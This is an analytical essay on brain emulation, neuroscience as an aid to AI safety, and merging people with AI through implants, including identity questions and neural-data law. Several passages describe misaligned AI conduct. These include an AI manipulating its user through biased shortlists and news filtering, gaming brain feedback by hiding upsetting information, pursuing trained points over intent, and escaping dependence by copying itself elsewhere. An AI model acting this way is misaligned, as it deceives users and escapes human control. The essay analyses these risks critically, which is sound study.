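An unfinished emulation may be more dangerous than a finished one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a true emulation of a human could be a great help, since it would be a powerful mind with human values. But researchers would have to solve the problem piece by piece, and they would learn to copy some of what makes people intelligent long before they could copy a person. AI companies could use that knowledge without including any of the human values. The essay concludes that solving nearly all of the problem would be great, but solving "anywhere between 5% and 95%" of it would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes any progress will most likely end up in that range.

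The essay also objects to the popular shortcut of training a model to fill gaps in data about the brain, for example by rewarding it until the whole system behaves sensibly. Each gap filled this way makes the result less like a person. It might act human for thirty seconds and then drift, as its artificial way of learning led it to think in ways no human would.

How serious this danger is depends on whether brains use methods that AI lacks and needs. They may well do so, since people learn a language from far fewer words than a language model does. If LeCun is right that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, a discovery about the brain could restart progress in AI, and the essay's warning deserves a lot of weight. If the forecasters who expect fast progress are right, AI companies will reach that level without help from neuroscience, and brain research will do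 little to speed them up. The essay also mentions the view that mapping the brain's connections is safe, or even helpful, if nobody tries to work out its learning rules, though the author believes this only "a little bit".

Scientists on the Human Brain Project, one of the largest brain projects, had been discussing such risks for years. The project began in 2013 with roughly a billion euros to spend over a decade, and it took over some of the goals of Blue Brain, an earlier attempt to simulate brain tissue in detail. Several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report. The Human Brain Project also had a division for ethics and society. In October 2015 its foresight group helped run a public online debate, which included a talk titled "Are the robots coming for our brain?" Outside experts spoke on subjects such as robot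 ethics and brain–computer interfaces, and the project's partners replied.

Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues (2018) described in *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* how the division handled the possibility that general AI could threaten human existence. They took it up because they thought their project might contribute significantly to AI. One team looked ahead to possible consequences and raised them with the researchers, and another dealt with ethical problems as they came up in the work. Aicardi and colleagues offered this practical experience to policymakers and described its limits.

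The project deserves credit for asking the question early, but its ethicists could influence only its own scientists. The AI systems that now worry people came from companies unconnected to the project, and talking to neuroscientists could not have slowed those companies down.

### Brain research as a help to safety

Mineault and colleagues think neuroscience could make AI safer. People are the only generally intelligent agents anyone knows well, and most of them cope with surprises, understand what others mean and cooperate. If researchers understood how the brain does these things, they might build the same abilities into machines.

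Mineault and colleagues want to copy only particular strengths of the brain. They don't claim that brains are safe in general, and they point out that humans wage war and are easy to manipulate. They examine about eight proposals, from simulating brains in detail to inspecting artificial networks with methods that researchers first developed for biological ones.

Their best-tested proposal concerns adversarial examples. Someone who knows how an image classifier works can make it label a school bus an ostrich by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Human vision is much harder to fool, so several groups trained artificial networks to classify pictures while also responding to them somewhat like neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse or monkey. These networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on altered or noisy pictures, with gains of 9% to 37%.

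Ordinary networks are a weak baseline, because engineers can already make networks more robust through adversarial training, which means showing them altered pictures while they learn. Mineault and colleagues compared this method with brain imitation in a simulation, using a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. They trained "student" networks on a small set of simple patterns. Under attack, students with no special training got 45% right, those that imitated the stand-in's internal activity got 62%, and those with adversarial training got 68%. Using both methods added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone. In a second simulation, with photographs, the benefit of imitation shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity, and recordings from real brains are noisy.

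They deserve credit for publishing a test so unflattering to their own proposal. The test also covers only one narrow kind of safety. A network that can't mistake a bus for an ostrich could still pursue the wrong goal, as the AI in the software-repair example did. Neuroscience would have to explain how brains come to care about other people to help with that problem. Mineault and colleagues propose inferring the brain's own reward functions, but this remains mostly an idea.

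Emulation would address the problem of goals more directly, since a copied person should keep that person's values. Bostrom gave this as one reason to prefer emulation to other routes. Another was the hope that people would understand such minds and be able to anticipate their arrival. Mineault and colleagues answer that human values include aggression and a desire for power, and that people may be unable to follow a mind that runs much faster than theirs. They also mention a workshop whose participants rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

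Two of the paper's contributors, Niccolò Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov, later wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation with Schons and others. The report lists easier alignment as one possible benefit, but it recommends gathering complete data on worms, flies and zebrafish and developing cheaper ways of mapping mammals. The LessWrong post argues that the benefit is unlikely ever to be large, because researchers can inspect the inside of a language model much more easily than a brain and can learn about human values by asking people. It roughly estimates a 1% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and that governments would also agree to stop AI for long enough to build them.

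Neuroscience could still help sooner, in a more modest way, by supplying methods to researchers who want to know what an AI is trying to do. These researchers need to find out what billions of simple units are doing together, a problem brain scientists have worked on for decades. Both groups can record from the units, switch some of them off and watch what changes. AI researchers have the easier job because they can read every unit exactly and repeat an experiment as often as they like, so methods that only partly work on a mouse may work better on an AI.

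## Whether a person joined to an AI would stay in control

Musk and Altman wanted people to merge with AI so that they wouldn't lose to it. Even if engineers built a safe implant that carried as much information as anyone wanted, and did so before superintelligence arrived, merging would protect the user only if she directed the joined mind and survived the process as the same person.

### Adviser, filter and initiator

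If an implant connected a woman to an AI that thinks far faster than she does, how much she decided would depend on what the AI did for her.

An AI adviser might consider 1,024 ways to invest a woman's savings and show her the best four. Picking one option out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. The AI supplies eight by shortlisting, and she supplies two by choosing from the shortlist. That needn't worry her if the AI is honest, because her choice among the four may settle everything she cares about. People already rely on doctors in this way, and they can ask for a second opinion. But an AI could steer her to a particular plan by listing it beside three bad ones.

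As a filter, the AI selects what reaches her. Some filter would be necessary because, as Kennedy feared, too much information might overwhelm the brain. Suppose there are ten true reports about the company that makes her implant, four favourable and six unfavourable. If the AI passes on all four favourable reports and only one unfavourable one, 80% of what she reads is favourable instead of 40%. She may reason perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. To notice the problem, she would have to look at something the AI hadn't selected, which she couldn't do if the implant handled all her senses.

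If the AI takes ten actions a second and the person can stop any of them but needs two seconds to judge each one, she can check one action in twenty. Managers of large organisations check an even smaller share, but they can tell their own actions from their employees', and someone with a brain implant might not be able to tell hers from the AI's. In the 1960s the physiologist José Delgado stimulated a patient's brain in a way that made him turn his head, and the patient explained each time that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients felt a strong desire to move, and at higher currents they believed they had moved when they hadn't. These effects are crude, and nobody has planted a particular decision in anyone's mind, but being able to stop the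 AI's actions would not protect a person from an implanted wish that she took for her own.

One could argue that a person joined to an AI stays in control because the AI is part of her, which makes its decisions hers. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything down in a notebook. They claimed that the notebook is part of his mind, just as other people's memories are part of theirs. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) suggest that a device that is part of its user's mind in this way may make him more autonomous, because he no longer depends on something outside himself. This reasoning works for Otto because he wrote the notebook himself and it has no aims. If a dishonest relative edited it, Otto would follow the new entries just as confidently, and calling the notebook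 part of his mind wouldn't make the relative's aims his.

### Attaching an AI does not align it

The AI in the software-repair example pursued points because of how its makers had trained it. Connecting it to a brain gives it new inputs and outputs but doesn't change that goal. The connection also lets it detect which of its actions the user notices, and may let it stimulate her brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned a machine that alters people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply, and a two-way implant would give such a machine the means to do this.

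The best reply is that the connection could help train the AI. An ordinary AI is scored after it finishes a task, whereas a joined AI could detect its user's unease within a second, thousands of times a day, including reactions she would never put into words. Some evidence supports this. People's brains produce a characteristic electrical signal when they see a mistake, and in 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues at Boston University and MIT used it to correct a robot that was sorting objects into the wrong bins. The scalp readings were often wrong, but implants might be more accurate. Supporters can also argue that an AI that experienced the world through a person for years would come to share her goals, and that it would have a reason to keep her well if it depended on her.

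Constant feedback from a person's brain would probably help an AI correct the mistakes she can recognise. But if the AI treats that feedback as a score, it can get a calm signal either by serving her or by hiding what would upset her. She also can't react to a flaw in a plan she doesn't understand, and an AI far more capable than she is will make many such plans. The AI's dependence on her would protect her only while it lasted, and the AI could end it by copying itself onto another computer.

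Merging with an AI can't replace alignment. If engineers know how to make an AI pursue what its user intends, she can have its help without surgery, and if they don't, an implant gives an unreliable system direct access to her brain. Feedback from her brain may be most useful for improving AI that is already roughly aligned and not much cleverer than she is, but it wouldn't protect her from a hostile one.

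### Whether the person survives

Schneider, who called the survival argument for merging "very twisted", also doubts that a person would survive merging with an AI. She and Turner imagine a shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, that sells a package called Merge. Over five years, it enhances all the customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. Whether to buy it depends on what a person is, and philosophers give at least four answers.

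On the psychological view, people survive as long as somebody later inherits their memories, beliefs and character in the right way. On the brain-based view, a person's thinking depends on a particular brain and can't move to another material, so Merge would kill anyone who used it. Someone who believes in souls has to ask whether the soul would stay with the new hardware. And if the self is an illusion, as some Buddhists and followers of David Hume hold, there was never a self that could survive or die.

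In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a paper he published in 2010, Chalmers (2014) tests these views with a thought experiment about a man called Dave. Each month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did, until no tissue is left after 100 months. Dave is surely still Dave after the first month, since 1% is so little. The same seems true of every later month, and if Dave is the same person after each replacement as he was before it, he is the same person at the end as at the start.

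Someone who rejects this conclusion could say that Dave dies in a particular month, such as the 51st, but if the surgeons had replaced one neuron at a time, this would mean that losing a single neuron killed him. It is more plausible that survival comes in degrees. If Dave keeps 99% of himself each month and the losses compound, he ends with 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If only original tissue counts, he ends with none. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, so this view might imply that ordinary life is gradually killing us.

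Defenders of the brain-based view can fairly respond that in ordinary life new molecules enter living cells, and most of the cells in the cortex last a lifetime. The brain continues while its material changes, whereas Dave's brain ceases to exist. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters, so the example can't settle the dispute.

The psychological view has trouble with copies. Suppose a scanner copies Dave into a computer without harming him. Chalmers calls the two results BioDave and DigiDave, and both have all of Dave's memories. BioDave naturally keeps the house and the friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original would make him Dave. One reply, which Chalmers takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Dave survives as both, as he might if surgeons put each half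 of his brain into a different body.

Chalmers leans towards the psychological view but says he finds the question very puzzling. He would hesitate before any procedure that scanned and destroyed his brain all at once. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would happily choose it over an increasingly slow biological life. Other philosophers are divided. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. Asked whether a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38% said yes and 31% said no.

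Turner and Schneider's argument against uploading is weaker than their warning. They say a mind can't be a program because a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, while minds exist in time and cause things to happen. But people who compare the mind to software usually mean a running program, which also exists in time and can do things such as land an aircraft.

Silicon might not support consciousness. Schneider proposes a chip test, in which surgeons replace a piece of the brain that supports consciousness with a chip and ask whether the patient has lost any experience. Chalmers thinks consciousness would remain if each replacement part did the same job as the original. Otherwise it would either vanish when one tiny component was replaced or fade while the patient sincerely insisted that nothing had changed, and he finds both hard to believe. The chip test can't settle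 whether he is right, because a patient with a perfect duplicate of the tissue would give the same reports whether or not any experience had gone. A failed test would still show that this kind of chip couldn't do the tissue's job.

It is also easier to argue that Dave survives than that a person merged with an AI would, because Dave's new parts work exactly like the old ones. To make someone more intelligent, the new parts would have to work better, which would change how the person thinks. Chalmers believes the original person would survive even a complete overhaul if it happened one component at a time, with "reasonable psychological continuity" at every stage. Someone who wanted to think a thousand times faster would still have to decide how much change is reasonable.

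Turner and Schneider recommend humility. They want regulators to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity as they disclose medical risks, perhaps with a counsellor like those who advise people before genetic tests. They also advise customers to add AI to an intact brain rather than replace brain tissue. This advice is sensible because the person would survive on the brain-based view of identity and very likely on the psychological one, though they warn that additions could also be too radical. But adding AI leaves the brain and the AI as two separate systems, and the person in the brain still has to control the AI.

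### Agency and personality under brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation provides the closest evidence on how a device in the brain affects a person. Surgeons have implanted stimulators in well over 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. These devices send regular pulses and have no aims of their own.

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's whose stimulator let him move but made him manic. He ran up debts and couldn't be reasoned with. When the stimulator was off he was calm but bedridden, and no setting gave him both movement and a stable mood. His doctors turned it off, judged him competent, and asked him to choose. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on. The doctors deserve credit for finding a moment when he could decide for himself, but someone whose AI never switched off would have no such moment.

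In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients before and after surgery that greatly improved their movement. Nineteen said afterwards that they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and one said he felt like a machine. But when Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some felt that it had made them more themselves. The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. In a 2015 study of Parkinson's patients by Catharine Lewis and colleagues, 22% of the patients noticed a change in their own personality, while 44% of carers noticed a change in the patients.

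Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues argued in 2018 that ethicists had inflated a "bubble" around this subject. They found that many articles about changed personality and identity relied on a few case reports and small interview studies, and that few researchers had measured personality before and after surgery. Apparent changes could also come from new drug regimens or the progress of the disease, and a sudden recovery can upset a marriage without altering anyone's character. Gilbert's criticism casts convincing doubt on claims about how common the changes are, but the Dutch case still happened, and Gilbert himself has interviewed patients who felt estranged from themselves. Stimulation can change what some people want, though nobody knows how often, and others may notice the change before the patient does.

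Gilbert also studied an implant that only gave advice, which the American company NeuroVista tested in Australia on people with severe epilepsy. The implant learned to recognise the brain activity that precedes a seizure and warned the user with a light on a handheld device. One participant, Rita Leggett, stopped having seizures because she could take medicine in time. She said that she and the device had become one, and it evidently strengthened her sense of agency. Another participant found the warnings depressing and felt less in control.

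### Who else has a hand on the implant

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and Leggett had to have her implant removed, even though she and her husband had offered to mortgage their house to buy the device. She told Gilbert in a later interview that she had never again felt as safe and secure.

More than 350 blind people had Second Sight's retinal implants when the company stopped supporting them and nearly collapsed in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that one user needed a brain scan but couldn't find out from the company whether it was safe with his implant. A person who did most of her thinking with a company's AI would have far more to lose. The philosophers Sandy Boucher and John Kendall Hawkins, quoted by Futurism, warn that dependence on such devices "could change us irrevocably" even if machines never become sentient or take control.

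Outsiders might also break in to a brain implant. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues in Belgium worked out the wireless protocol of a commercial brain stimulator and found that it had no effective protection. An attacker close enough to the patient could have changed the settings. No such attack on a patient is known, and encryption would stop most of them. Reading data is easier. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed pictures of digits, banks and faces to 28 volunteers wearing a cheap gaming headset made by Emotiv. The brain's response to familiar items reduced the uncertainty about private facts, such as the first digit of a PIN, by roughly 15 to 40% compared with guessing. The leak was modest, but an implant would record much more.

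Some employers already monitor their workers' brains on a small scale. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that track the alertness of truck drivers and miners. An electric power company in China has reportedly sent workers home after sensors in their hats gave a warning. These uses may prevent accidents. An employer would have more control over its staff if it required an enhancement, or owned the software that filtered what they perceived. Armies have even more power to require enhancements. The American military made anthrax vaccination compulsory for troops in 1998 and punished people who refused. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists coercion and military use among the risks of neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence the nervous system.

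Turner and Schneider worry that only the rich could afford enhancement. If implants work, owners could earn more and use the money to buy the next version, so the gap between rich and poor would tend to grow. Joe Allen, a conservative critic of transhumanism quoted by SoylentNews, says young people have been told to expect life as "pets to the machines or to billionaires with machines". Subsidies could narrow the gap, but control of the implant matters as much as access to it. A poor person with a free implant that selects her news on behalf of an advertiser might have been better off without it.

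### The rules on neural data

In November 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global neurotechnology standard, which addresses several of these dangers. Under the standard, no one should be coerced into using neurotechnology. Use at work should be strictly voluntary, and employees should be able to opt out at any time. Healthy children should not get neurotechnology to improve their performance. UNESCO also asks governments to deal with nudging, marketing during sleep, and "closed-loop" products that read a person's state and respond to it, a category that would include an AI filter.

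According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, governments should prohibit even indirect pressure to use enhancements. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against the pressure Phoenix predicts, which comes from a colleague who gets more done. UNESCO's recommendation also isn't legally binding. Dafna Feinholz, who leads UNESCO's work on bioethics, told UN News (2025) that people must control what these tools do because people make them. That states the aim well, but governments can only require forms of control that engineers know how to build.

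Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. The protection has had practical effect at least once. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports that in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase the brain data it had collected from a former senator. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, a legal analysis, argues that the judges missed a chance to establish the basis for that protection. *Neurorights in the Constitution* quotes critics who find Chile's reforms "vague and premature".

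The United States has no federal law on neural data, and a bill that would have ordered a study of the subject has stalled. Several states have acted. The table draws on the Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, and Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026).

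| State | In force from | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive, within a category of data used to identify people |
| California | January 2025 | Lets people see, delete and limit the use of neural data; the stricter rules apply only when a company uses it to infer something about them |
| Montana | October 2025 | Extends protections for genetic data to data from neurotechnology |
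| Connecticut | July 2026 | Requires consent, but covers only the brain and spinal cord |
| California (employers) | January 2027 | Bars AI tools that collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions, except for safety and some federal work |

Legal protection depends partly on definitions. Meta sells a wristband that reads the signals going to the hand's muscles. Those signals come from the peripheral nervous system, which California's definition includes and Connecticut's leaves out. Protection also depends on enforcement. An employer who breaks California's new law faces a fine of up to 500 dollars per violation. Vermont has recognised a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, which seems to be what a person with an AI implant would need, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) notes that the law contains no means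 of enforcement.

Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of new technology at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that neural data needs its own laws. She told POLITICO that anything it can reveal today "can be revealed through other means", and that a law should cover inferences about mental states in general. If one insurer learned from a headband's neural data that a customer was depressed, and another inferred it from her sleep, heart rate and typing, a law limited to neural data would restrain only the first insurer, although the harm to her would be the same.

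The Neurorights Foundation, which helped write several of these laws, wants to keep them narrow. It argues that data from other sensors is much less sensitive, and that all four states that had passed such laws considered the broader approach and rejected it, partly because many more companies would oppose it. That is good advice for passing a bill, but it doesn't answer Wexler's point about harm. UNESCO's recommendation covers both kinds of data. So does a new Delaware law, which suggests that the broader approach can pass. According to CoastTV's *Meyer signs two bills expanding data privacy protections in Delaware*, the law lists neural data as sensitive and treats inferences that reveal sensitive facts, such as a mental health condition, the same way.

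Wexler is largely right about headbands and watches. Implants are a partial exception, because experimental ones have decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, which heart monitors cannot do. So far this affects only a few dozen patients, so legislators have time to write a careful rule.

Privacy laws mostly govern what a company may learn from a brain, but a person joined to an AI also needs to know whose interests the AI serves. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine discusses the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat companies that hold people's data as fiduciaries. Like a lawyer or a trustee, they would owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty, whatever the terms of service said. A company with that duty couldn't let its implant steer the user towards an advertiser. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that the duty to users would clash with the duty companies owe their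 shareholders. Legislators could decide which duty comes first. But a company can be loyal to its users only if its AI does what the company intends, so even the best law would depend on solving the alignment problem.
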